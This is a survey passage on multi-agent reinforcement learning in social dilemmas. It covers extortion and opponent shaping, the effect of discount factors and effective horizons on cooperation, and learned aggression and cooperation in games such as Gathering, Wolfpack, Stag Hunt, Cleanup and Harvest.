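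In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with memory, a slow learner that reciprocates can teach a fast learner to cooperate. The fast learner gains from cooperating if its partner is sufficiently more likely to cooperate after the fast learner cooperates than after it defects. Wolfe and Plotkin call this difference in probability the degree of reciprocity. In the running example without discounting, it must exceed 1/3, and for tit-for-tat it is 1.

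This cooperation may not last if the slow agent is also a naive learner, because its best response to a partner that now cooperates unconditionally is to defect. At a learning rate of 0.001, the slow agent takes about 670 updates to lower its probability of returning cooperation from 1 to 1/3, the point at which its partner no longer gains from cooperating. Until then, the slow agent exploits its partner more and more, and the partner's best response is still to cooperate.

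### Extorting a learner

If the slow agent stopped partway through this decline, it would be using what Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, call an extortion strategy. Such a strategy fixes the ratio between the two players' gains over mutual defection. If χ is the extortion factor, the players' average rewards satisfy

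extortioner's reward − P = χ × (partner's reward − P)

whatever the partner does. The partner can raise its own reward only by raising the extortioner's reward χ times as much.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a simple version of extortion for players that respond only to the other's last move. The extortioner always defects after its partner defects. In the running example, it cooperates after its partner cooperates with probability (3 + χ)/(1 + 3χ). The table shows the average rewards once the partner has learned to cooperate fully.

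| Extortion factor χ | Chance of returning cooperation | Extortioner's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 60% | 3.40 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 50% | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| Approaching infinity | 33% | 3.67 | 1.00 |

At an extortion factor of 3, a partner earns 1 if it always defects, because the extortioner then defects too, and 1.8 if it always cooperates. A learner that maximizes only its own reward therefore cooperates, even though the split is unequal.

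Press and Dyson tested an extortioner against a partner that repeatedly took small steps that raised its own score, using payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the extortioner reached its maximum of 3.94 points a round, while its partner got 1.59. They did not prove that play against every learner would reach these scores.

In the laboratory experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people often gave in to extortionate computer programs, despite the expectation that a partner who knew the extortioner could change its strategy might hold out for a fairer split. More than half of the extortioners ended with an average score above that of mutual cooperation. Extortion did better than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, which may have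 made holding out seem pointless.

Once an extortioner has taught its partner to cooperate, it must resist always defecting, which would earn it even more in the short run. Hilbe and colleagues simulated this problem with 80 hosts, each playing against its own group of 25 symbionts, organisms that live in or on it. Each payoff was one point lower than in the running example. All the organisms started as unconditional cooperators, and their strategies evolved through selection and mutation.

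When hosts and symbionts evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times as fast, they gained at first by exploiting their hosts. Later the hosts evolved extortion strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus.

The hosts probably avoided permanent defection because their symbionts had time to respond before the hosts reproduced. A host that defected too much met defecting symbionts and had fewer offspring. Selection among hosts therefore reflected the symbionts' response, whereas a slow naive learner computes its gradient as if its partner were fixed. An agent can get the same benefit by evaluating a policy only after its partner has adapted to that policy.

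In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) used a similar idea for M-FOS, the shaping method that Lee and colleagues later tested. M-FOS treats each complete game as one step in a longer game and maximises its total reward while its partner learns. The table gives average rewards against naive learners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. In Chicken, each player received 0 for mutual cooperation and −100 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector received 1 and the cooperator received −1.

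| Game | Each of two naive learners | M-FOS against a naive learner | Naive learner against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | −1.98 | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Repeated Chicken | 0.00 | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| Coins | 4.25 | 44.26 | −24.62 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive learner earned less against M-FOS than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. A fixed extortion strategy cannot push a partner that has finished learning below that level. M-FOS pushed the naive learner below it by changing its own policy while the learner was still adapting. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated, then switched repeatedly between extortion and defection. Against a partner that always had access to M-FOS's next policy and took a thousand gradient steps to respond to it, M-FOS settled on something close to ordinary extortion and earned −0.71.

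An agent therefore does not have to change its behaviour slowly to exploit another. Against the naive learner, M-FOS could choose a new policy after every game, but it chose those policies for their effects over 100 of its partner's updates.

Both agents can lose when both try to lead. Two LOLA learners averaged −85.96 in this version of Chicken because each kept defecting to force the other to give way. LOLA beat M-FOS 0.87 to −0.94 when M-FOS had to start from a random policy, but M-FOS won 0.5 to −1.5 when it could choose its initial policy.

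### Experiments with different speeds

There appears to be no published deep reinforcement learning experiment that changes only one agent's learning rate in a mixed-motive game and measures who gains. The closest work compares different kinds of adaptation, such as a neural network's response within a game and the slower changes to its weights.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained networks on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network saw the whole history of the current game, so it could adapt to its partner during play without changing its weights. Weis and colleagues first trained a network against many random fixed strategies, and it learned to find a good response to each within a game. They then froze its weights and trained a second network against it. The second network learned to extort the first by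 exploiting its rapid adaptation. When two such extortioners trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative.

Networks also learned to cooperate without these separate stages, even as independent actor-critic learners, when they played half their games against another learning network and half against random fixed strategies. They defected if they trained only against another learner, or if they trained on the mixture but were told who their partner was, so meeting varied partners was not enough. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depended on the networks having to work out their partner's strategy during play, which made them open to influence. They did not vary the speed of the weight updates, so the experiment does not show how large a difference in learning rates would produce the same effect.

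Studies of simpler learners have varied learning rates directly, with mixed results. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) found that making one player learn faster did not change which outcomes were stable. *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studied agents that act on predictions from a model they learn. Pairs generally reached lasting cooperation more often when their learning rates were similar, because both agents had to try cooperating at the same time.

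In Wolfe and Plotkin's population of gradient learners, different learning rates helped cooperation instead. All agents became less forgiving early on, but some slow learners that had started out highly reciprocal stayed that way and later made cooperation worthwhile for the others. The differences in speed mattered mainly during this early phase. The population still learned to cooperate if every agent switched to the same low rate afterwards, but a population that started with equal rates did not learn to cooperate if the rates were varied only at that point.

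An agent's belief about how fast its partner learns can also affect whether the two cooperate. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* kept the actual learning rates of two LOLA agents equal and varied the rate that each assumed for the other. Agents that assumed a very low rate behaved like naive learners and ended up defecting. Cooperation was almost certain when each agent assumed that its partner learned about three times as fast as it did.

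## Discount factors and how far ahead learners look

In the running example, win-stay, lose-shift can sustain cooperation once the discount factor exceeds 1/2. Most experiments in larger environments use about 0.99, but even that may be too low to sustain cooperation, because discounting applies to every step. A step in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a whole round, whereas a step in Clean Up is a single movement on a grid, and the effects of an agent's behaviour may take hundreds of movements to appear.

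### The effective horizon

A reward n steps away has a weight of γⁿ. Over all future steps, these weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers often call the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, although a reward 100 steps away still has a weight of 0.37. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly as the number of steps that contain all but a chosen share of the total weight. The table uses a share of 5%.

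| Discount factor | 1/(1 − γ) | Steps containing 95% of the weight | Weight of a reward 500 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 59 | Almost 0 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 149 | 0.004% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 299 | 0.66% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 61% |

Leibo and colleagues, Guo and colleagues and *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024) all use a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps. Some researchers choose an even shorter horizon, with a discount factor of 0.98 in *D3C* (2020) and 0.95 for rewards from the environment in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021).

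Suppose several agents share an orchard for 1,000 steps. If they all pick with restraint, each earns 0.1 apples a step throughout. If they all pick as fast as they can, each earns 0.2 apples a step until the orchard dies at step 400. Restraint yields 100 apples per agent and greed yields 80. But with a discount factor of 0.99, restraint is worth 10.0 at the first step and greed is worth 19.6, because everything after step 400 has less than 2% of the total weight. Restraint is worth more only if the discount factor is above about 0.9992.

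An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would therefore deplete this orchard even if it could choose for the whole group. This is not a social dilemma under the agents' discounted rewards, but a researcher who adds up undiscounted rewards will record a tragedy of the commons. The agents give the collapse more weight as it approaches, but most of the stock may be gone by then.

Designers usually choose a discount factor of 0.99 to make training easier, and rarely because they want impatient agents. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the real objective is often an undiscounted total, such as a game score, which discounting makes easier to optimise. Estimates that include distant rewards are noisy because those rewards depend on many chance events. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes discounting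 as a way to reduce this noise, though it biases the objective. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reviews evidence that a lower discount factor can improve results when data are scarce or approximation errors are large. No single value suits every task. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that for any effective horizon, there is a task that needs a longer one.

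### Why deep learners look less far than the formula suggests

The effective horizon is how far ahead rewards would noticeably affect an agent's choices if its value estimates were correct. In practice, a deep learner may not learn about effects well within that horizon.

One reason is that agents learn from short stretches of play. In *D3C*, each update uses 100 steps, and Guo and colleagues use 100 or 1,000, depending on the configuration. Anything that happens after a stretch ends affects the update only through the network's own estimate of future reward. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. PPO usually shortens the stretch further by multiplying the weight of each later prediction error by a factor λ as well as γ. With γ = 0.99 and the common choice of λ = 0.95, the horizon for these errors is 1/(1 − 0.9405), or about 17 steps.

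Information about a more distant collapse passes back through a chain of estimates, and errors accumulate along the way. If every update overestimates by 0.01 apples, the long-run estimate can be too high by 0.01/(1 − γ), which is one apple at γ = 0.99. At the same discount factor, a loss of 100 apples 500 steps from now counts for only 0.66 apples, so this bias can outweigh it.

Bootstrapping is riskier when agents cannot see the whole environment. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses a learner that cannot observe part of a changing state. One-step bootstrapping leads it to a worse policy than it could have learned from the same observations. This performance gap halves only when the bootstrap horizon reaches 1.9 to 3.4 times the hidden state's correlation time, roughly how long the state stays similar to its past values. If the same relation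 held for agents with a 17-step horizon, the gap would halve only for hidden states with correlation times of up to about 5 to 9 steps. Agents in Harvest see only a 15 × 15 window of the map, and the stock of apples outside it can change much more slowly than that.

The end of an episode also limits how far ahead an agent looks. If its update counts no rewards after step 1,000, an agent that depletes the orchard at step 950 loses at most 50 steps of apples. The final steps resemble the last round of a repeated game, when nobody can retaliate. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, both players should defect in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. An agent that cannot tell how much time has passed cannot apply this reasoning, but a network with memory may learn to estimate the time. *Quantifying the Self-Interest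 Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses such networks with episodes of 2,000 steps, which puts the end further away but also leaves more of the episode beyond the horizon set by the agents' discount factor.

### Cooperation through the partner's response

An agent that looks far enough ahead may cooperate because its partner will respond. In the running example, an agent loses one point by cooperating and gains three when its partner cooperates. If the partner responds n steps later, cooperating increases the agent's discounted return only if 3γⁿ > 1, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the partner must respond within 109 steps, and its response must depend on what the agent did.

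The response to an agent's choice can also come from a different partner. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (September 2026), Geng and colleagues studied populations in which agents meet random partners and see each partner's reputation with probability q. An agent gains a good reputation by cooperating and a bad one by defecting. Cooperating with partners who have good reputations is stable if γq > c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b the benefit to the partner. Seeing reputations less often therefore has the same effect as discounting the future more. In simulations of this rule, 100 agents that started as defectors learned to cooperate, but they only had to learn how to treat partners with good reputations, because the researchers made them always defect against the others.

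*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested language models that could gossip about one another in a donation game. Most models cooperated more when the discount factor was 0.99 than when it was 0.5 or 0.1. These models used the discount factor in their reasoning and did not learn from rewards, so the result does not show that a reinforcement learner would learn the same behaviour.

*Collective cooperative intelligence* notes that reciprocity is hard to stabilise in large groups of mostly anonymous participants. Agents in such groups may have a better reason to cooperate if their own actions change the environment.

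### Cooperation through the environment

Geng and colleagues analysed a donation game in which the benefit of cooperation depends on the state of the environment: b_A in a productive state and a smaller b_B in a degraded one. The next state is productive if both agents cooperate and degraded otherwise. The agents see the current state but not each other's past moves.

Suppose both agents cooperate in both states. An agent that defects once saves c now, but the next round takes place in the degraded state, where its partner's cooperation is worth less. The environment then recovers. Cooperation is therefore stable if

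γ(b_A − b_B) > c

With the simulations' values of b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, the discount factor must exceed 1/3 for unconditional cooperation to be stable. Exploration at a rate of 0.1 raises this threshold only to 0.37. Unconditional cooperation is never stable in an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but here a defector is worse off even if its partner never retaliates.

The agents could also cooperate only in the productive state, which requires γ > c/b_A, or 0.2. Like grim trigger, this strategy is vulnerable to accidents and becomes unstable if agents are too patient. For the payoffs above and an exploration rate of 0.01, the full formula gives an upper limit of about 0.985 on γ.

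Geng and colleagues extended the analysis to a public goods game with groups of k agents. Each agent can pay c into a pot, which the game multiplies by r_A or r_B, depending on the state, and divides equally among all k. The chance that the environment degrades equals the share of agents who defect, and it recovers only if everybody cooperates. When recovery is then certain and γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, full cooperation is stable if

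k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

The simulations used r_A = 2.8 and r_B = 1.2, so the limit is 4.4 even for agents with almost no discounting. In a larger group, each member has less effect on the environment and gets a smaller share of the pot.

The paper's supplement gives a more general formula that includes slow recovery. For the same multipliers, the table shows the lowest discount factor at which full cooperation is stable under this formula.

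| Group size | Certain recovery when all cooperate | 5% chance of recovery per round when all cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 5 | Never stable | 0.95 |
| 10 | Never stable | 0.96 |
| 30 | Never stable | 0.99 |

Lasting damage gives members of much larger groups a reason to cooperate, but only if they are patient. In the degraded state they have to keep contributing for an average of 20 rounds before the environment recovers, and impatient agents would stop.

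In theory, groups of any size can cooperate in the productive state and defect in the degraded one if γ is close enough to 1. In practice, accidental actions from exploration would probably prevent this. At an exploration rate of 0.01, the environment would degrade after about 200 rounds on average. To restore it, three agents would all have to cooperate by accident in the same round, which has a one in eight million chance of happening.

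These thresholds assume that agents store values in tables, learn slowly and rarely explore. They also show only that agents already near cooperation stay there. Mutual defection is also stable at any discount factor when agents rarely explore. In the simulations, agents that started as defectors still learned to cooperate in both versions of the game. In the public goods game, which had 105 agents, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew. All the simulations used a discount factor of 0.999, so they do not test how patience affects cooperation.

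### When patience removes the dilemma

An earlier study, *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020), found that patience can make cooperation the only equilibrium in a model of collective action where a shared environment may collapse. Barfuss reproduces the result for two agents in a university lecture, *Dynamic Interactions*. Each year, the agents each earn 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator −2. The environment has a 2% chance of collapsing each year if both defect and a 1% chance if only one does. After a collapse, both agents receive a fixed bad payoff every year, and the chance of recovery is only 0.01% a year.

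The agents ignore each other's past behaviour, so they cannot reciprocate. The table shows the discount factors at which their incentives change, calculated from the formulas in the lecture.

| Yearly payoff after collapse | Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium | Mutual defection stops being one |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.980 | Never |
| −5 | 0.970 | 0.995 |
| −7 | 0.960 | 0.984 |

Greed disappears at the first threshold. Fear disappears at the second, and cooperating is then better whatever the partner does. If the collapse is too mild, fear remains however patient the agents are. With a payoff of −5, agents need an effective horizon of about 33 years to sustain cooperation and 190 years to have no reason to defect.

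A lone cooperator in this model halves the risk of a disaster that would hurt it too. By contrast, one defector is enough to degrade the environment in Geng and colleagues' donation game, so a lone cooperator achieves nothing and mutual defection remains stable. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), the original study also used actor-critic learners to find the conditions for cooperation.

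Environmental feedback does not always help. Barfuss, Donges and Bethge found in *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements* that the possibility of sudden collapse can create incentives that harm conservation as well as ones that support it. Agents may also not know what state the environment is in. In earlier models, a changing environment could favour cooperation even when each state on its own disfavoured it. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* points out that these models assumed players always knew the current state.

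### When patience leads to more defection

A higher discount factor γ favours behaviour whose reward comes later, whether or not that behaviour benefits anyone else. If a behaviour reduces the agent's reward by x now and increases it by y after n steps, it is worthwhile for the agent when γⁿy > x. If y is smaller than x, as when most of the benefit goes to others, no discount factor is high enough to make the behaviour worthwhile.

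Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma normally brings an immediate benefit, but the benefit of an attack can come later. In Gathering, one of the games that Leibo and colleagues studied, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a rival for a while. The attacker earns nothing for the hits and gains only by collecting more apples while its rival is away.

Suppose an agent normally earns 0.1 apples a step. It can stop collecting for 10 steps to remove its rival, and then earn an extra 0.05 apples a step for 50 steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gives up 0.65 discounted apples to gain 0.17. At 0.99, it gives up 0.96 to gain 1.79. The attack is worthwhile only above about 0.966, so an agent with a lower discount factor would leave its rival alone even if it were just as selfish. This fits the finding that more patient agents became more aggressive in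 Gathering.

More patience could reverse this if attacks also hurt the attacker later, such as through retaliation or the loss of a shared resource. In the orchard example, restraint was worth more only when the discount factor was above 0.9992. Agents with a discount factor of 0.99 can therefore value the future enough to profit from attacking a rival, but not enough to preserve the apples they are fighting over.

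## Scarcity, network size and learned aggression in Gathering

Leibo and colleagues built Gathering to find out when agents would learn to attack each other. They paired it with a hunting game, Wolfpack, in which a larger neural network had an effect on cooperation opposite to its effect in Gathering.

### The two games

In Gathering, agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed number of steps, so the agents cannot permanently deplete the apples as they can in Harvest. An agent can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove a rival. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to compete for apples.

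In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance (the capture radius) receives a reward, and the reward per wolf is higher if both are there. The higher reward reflects that two wolves can guard the carcass from scavengers, which a lone wolf may fail to do. The wolves learned to cooperate either by meeting first and hunting as a pair, or by having one find the prey and wait beside it for the other.

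Each agent learned independently with its own deep Q-network, which had two hidden layers of 32 units by default. The agent saw a coloured image of the grid that covered 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. Agents in Gathering trained for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

### Scarce apples and long removals

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by dividing the number of times an agent fired its beam, including misses, by the time both agents were in play. An agent that picks one of eight actions at random fires in 12.5% of steps, so even a peaceful agent has to learn to stop firing. At the final exploration rate of 0.1, random choices still make it fire in about 1.25% of steps.

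Agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired much less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When aggression changed later, it almost always increased.

A simple calculation shows why both factors matter. Suppose an agent can collect at most 0.2 apples per step, two agents share the crop equally, and every attack succeeds but takes 10 steps, during which the attacker collects nothing. The table omits discounting.

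| Apples grown per step | Each agent's share | One agent alone | Extra apples per step while the rival is away | Removal time needed to repay the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | No length is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 30 steps |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 10 steps |

In the first row, each agent already collects apples as fast as it can, so removing the rival gains nothing. This matches Leibo and colleagues' finding that even agents with a high discount factor did not learn to attack in the most abundant settings. As apples become scarcer, the attacker gains more relative to what it gives up, so a shorter removal is enough to make the attack worthwhile.

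Other games show a similar pattern. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), agents first learned not to use their beams because apples were plentiful, and began to use them once their own harvesting had made apples scarce. In *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018), about 225 agents gathered food without killing each other, but with 630 agents, those far from the food began to kill others. This result is weaker evidence about scarcity because the study trained agents centrally and rewarded them directly for attacking in groups.

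The effect of removal time also fits a more recent result. In the version of Harvest used in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a hit only moves the target to a random starting point. Use of the beam fell towards zero under all but two of the algorithms tested. These algorithms were not plain independent learners, so their training method may also have contributed.

### Estimating payoffs from trained policies

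Leibo and colleagues then asked which kind of social dilemma the agents faced. They took policies from opposite extremes of the first experiment, classing those trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperative and those trained with scarce apples and long removals as defecting.

For each combination of regrowth time and removal time, they played policies from the two sets against each other, one episode at a time, until the average payoffs settled.

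Some combinations did not meet the conditions for a social dilemma, but most of those that did were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. The fear arises because an agent that never fires at an aggressive rival never gets time alone with the apples. If both agents are aggressive, they remove each other in turn and each gets some. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt games, depending on the capture radius and the group reward.

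A weakness of this method is that it compares policies in environments different from the ones they learned in. A peaceful policy trained where apples were plentiful may do badly where they are scarce partly because it never trained under those conditions.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, avoided this problem by changing the rewards instead of the environment. They rebuilt Gathering with apples that grew back after 40 frames and hits that removed an agent for 20, and trained independent actor-critic agents. They got a defecting policy by training agents only on their own reward, and a cooperative policy by adding half of the other agent's reward. They then blended the two policies in different proportions. Whatever its partner did, an agent earned more with a less cooperative blend, but the pair earned more in total when both were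 more cooperative. The game was therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma even when the environment was fixed and the learning algorithm was different.

### Conditional aggression

The agents in Gathering had to learn a policy made up of individual movements and shots, and how aggressive it became depended on the environment and on the agents' own settings. If they could only have chosen once between a peaceful and an aggressive policy, a Prisoner's Dilemma payoff table would predict aggression from both.

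Leibo and colleagues thus showed that independent learners become aggressive under certain conditions, not that they always end up defecting. The unconditional summary in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, published in May 2026, fits the scarce orchards reasonably well but not the abundant ones. In an orchard with plentiful apples, agents would leave each other alone without any remedy, so a researcher who tested a remedy there without running untreated agents for comparison could wrongly credit it for the peace.

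### When defection is the harder skill

In their last experiment, Leibo and colleagues changed the agents and compared two values of each setting across a range of environments.

| Change to the agents | Aggression in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger replay buffer | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

Leibo and colleagues explain the discount factor's effect only for Gathering, where an attack brings its benefit later. Its effect in Wolfpack is harder to understand, because a wolf that waits for its partner also gives up an immediate reward for a later, larger one.

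The two replay buffers held 100,000 and 1 million experiences, roughly the last 100 and the last 1,000 episodes. Leibo and colleagues, who call the buffer size the "batch size", suggest that a larger buffer gives an agent more experience of the other's behaviour. In Gathering, this would help agents dodge the beam more than it helps them aim, and in Wolfpack it would help the wolves coordinate. But a larger buffer also contains more outdated experience, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

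The effect of network size depends on which behaviour is harder to learn. An agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack, it has to find the rival, line up with it and hit it twice while it moves. A small network may never learn to do this well enough to make attacks worthwhile. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler because a wolf can ignore its partner, whereas hunting together requires both wolves to coordinate their positions and timing.

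The earlier calculation for Gathering can include skill. Suppose the orchard grows 0.2 apples a step and a successful attack removes the rival for 25 steps. An agent gives up 1 apple to attempt an attack and gains 2.5 if it succeeds, so attacking is worthwhile only if more than 40% of attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time loses half an apple per attempt on average and learns not to fire. An equally selfish agent in the same game that succeeds 60% of the time gains half an apple per attempt on average and learns to attack.

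The same reasoning favours defection in Wolfpack. Suppose a wolf can catch the prey alone now for 1 point, or wait for its partner and get 3 points if they catch the prey and nothing if it escapes. Waiting is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. Wolves too clumsy to manage that learn to hunt alone, even though skilled wolves would earn three times as much by hunting together.

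A learner can judge a behaviour only by the reward it gets at its current level of skill. An agent may therefore be peaceful because it cannot yet defect effectively, and it could stop being peaceful as it improves. This may be why, when aggression in Gathering changed late in training, it almost always increased. The payoff tables do not show this effect because they contain only the rewards of policies that agents have already learned.

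The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Leibo and colleagues compared only two network sizes, and beam use does not show whether the larger network aimed better. Hit rates would have tested the explanation more directly. No one appears to have directly replicated the results for network size and replay buffers with newer algorithms.

Some related experiments separate skill from motive more clearly. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) trained one, two or three predators to catch a prey that was also learning. Each agent learned independently, using its own improved version of a deep Q-network. When the predators were at least as fast as the prey, a lone predator succeeded in about 99% of episodes, so predators had little reason to cooperate. When they accelerated only 80% as fast as the prey, a lone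 predator rarely succeeded.

In this slow condition, predators that were all rewarded for any capture learned to divide the work, with some chasing the prey and others blocking its escape. When only the predator that made the capture was rewarded, a clear division of roles was less likely, and two predators both tended to chase. With three predators, however, the success rate was similar under both reward schemes, probably because they could use one another and the edges of the area to trap the prey. Coordinated hunting requires hunting alone to be difficult, but it does not always require a large network, since these predators learned it with two shared layers of 64 units followed by branches of 32.

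Large language models can skip the slow process of learning to aim. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), models wrote programs to play Gathering with ten agents, using ready-made functions for finding routes and aiming the beam. The models revised each program based on its results. When they received only the average reward, they wrote elaborate combat systems that wasted actions. When they also received measures such as equality and the time agents spent in play, they wrote programs that divided the orchard into territories and never attacked. Total reward rose only slightly, from 4.58 to 4.59 apples a step with one model and from 3.47 to 3.53 with the other.

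*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) points out that when one program controls every agent, the task becomes one of coordination, because no agent can gain by using a different program. These programs therefore did not face the original dilemma. Even so, the territories show that the most productive way to play Gathering peacefully also takes skill. Leibo and colleagues had noted that agents may need to coordinate to avoid heading for the same apple.

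Greater capability therefore has no fixed effect on cooperation. In a different kind of test, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found almost no correlation between general capability and cooperation among eight language models, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

### A stag that moves at random

The environment can also change how hard cooperation is to learn. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) puts the Stag Hunt on a 5 × 5 grid with two agents, one stag and two plants. Two agents that reach the stag together earn 25 points each, while an agent that reaches it alone loses 1 point. An agent that forages by reaching a plant earns 2 points, and this counts as defection. The episode ends once both agents have received a reward.

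Yasir and colleagues created eight versions of the game by varying whether the agents started in fixed or random positions, whether the stag did, and whether the stag walked towards the nearest agent or moved at random. They trained pairs of independent PPO agents five times in each version, for 4 million steps per run.

The agents learned to hunt together in many episodes in all four versions where the stag approached them. In three of the four versions where the stag moved at random, the agents almost always foraged, and their combined reward rarely exceeded 4 points out of a possible 50. Training for 12 times as long and searching for better settings did not help.

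The agents could nevertheless hunt in these three versions. Yasir and colleagues trained new pairs with no reward for foraging and a small penalty for each step, then restored the original rewards. These pairs continued to hunt and earned far more than the foragers. The researchers then used Leibo and colleagues' method to estimate payoffs between hunters and foragers. The table averages the two players' results. Its last column uses these payoffs to show how often a partner must use the hunting policy for hunting to be the better choice.

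| Starting positions (stag moves at random) | Both hunt | Hunter with a forager | Forager with a hunter | Both forage | Hunting is better if the partner hunts more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and stag fixed | 15.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 11% |
| Agents random, stag fixed | 10.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Agents and stag random | 8.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 19% |

All three are Stag Hunts, and foraging is an equilibrium in each. Yasir and colleagues call it the risk-dominant equilibrium. But in such a game, "risk-dominant" usually describes the choice that has the higher expected payoff when the partner is equally likely to hunt or forage, and here that is clearly hunting. Risk alone therefore cannot explain why agents settled on foraging.

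The payoffs in the table come from agents that already know how to hunt. An untrained pair will rarely reach a randomly moving stag at the same moment, but either agent can easily find a plant by chance. Each therefore learns to forage before it has been rewarded much for hunting. Early success at hunting is more likely if the stag walks towards the agents.

Yasir and colleagues attribute the result to environmental complexity, measured by the number of random features. This explanation does not fully fit their results, because agents learned to hunt when both the stag's starting position and its movement were random, but not when only its movement was random.

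A single central policy, trained to control both agents and maximise their combined reward, also ended up foraging in the same three versions. It had no partner that could defect and no individual reward to maximise, so neither selfishness nor independent learning was necessary for the failure. In these environments, an outcome that looks like mutual defection can arise simply because cooperation is hard to discover.

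## Free-riding and depletion in Cleanup and Harvest

Cleanup and Harvest are two standard tests of whether learners can cooperate. In both games, agents have a selfish reason to defect, but cooperation is also hard to learn, so we cannot tell from a low score alone whether selfish incentives or the difficulty of learning caused it.

### How the games work

In Cleanup (also spelled Clean Up), an agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats. The apples grow in a field, but their growth depends on a river some distance away. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, set the rules as follows:

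1. At each step, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40% of it.
2. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. At 40% they stop growing.
3. Each episode starts with the river just past this limit, so nobody can eat until somebody has cleaned.
4. To clean, an agent has to leave the field, walk to the river and fire a cleaning beam at the waste. This earns no points.
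5. New apples then appear in the field, where any agent can eat them.

In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, and faster when more are nearby. Once agents have eaten every apple in an area, nothing grows there until the next episode. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues introduced this game for learning agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, and later versions changed the growth rates. The table shows the average number of steps an eaten apple takes to grow back if the number of apples within two squares stays the same.

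| Apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never | Never |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 3 or 4 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 or more | 10 | 20 | 40 |

An episode usually lasts 1,000 steps, so in the version by Guo and colleagues, a patch with only one apple left is unlikely to recover before the episode ends.

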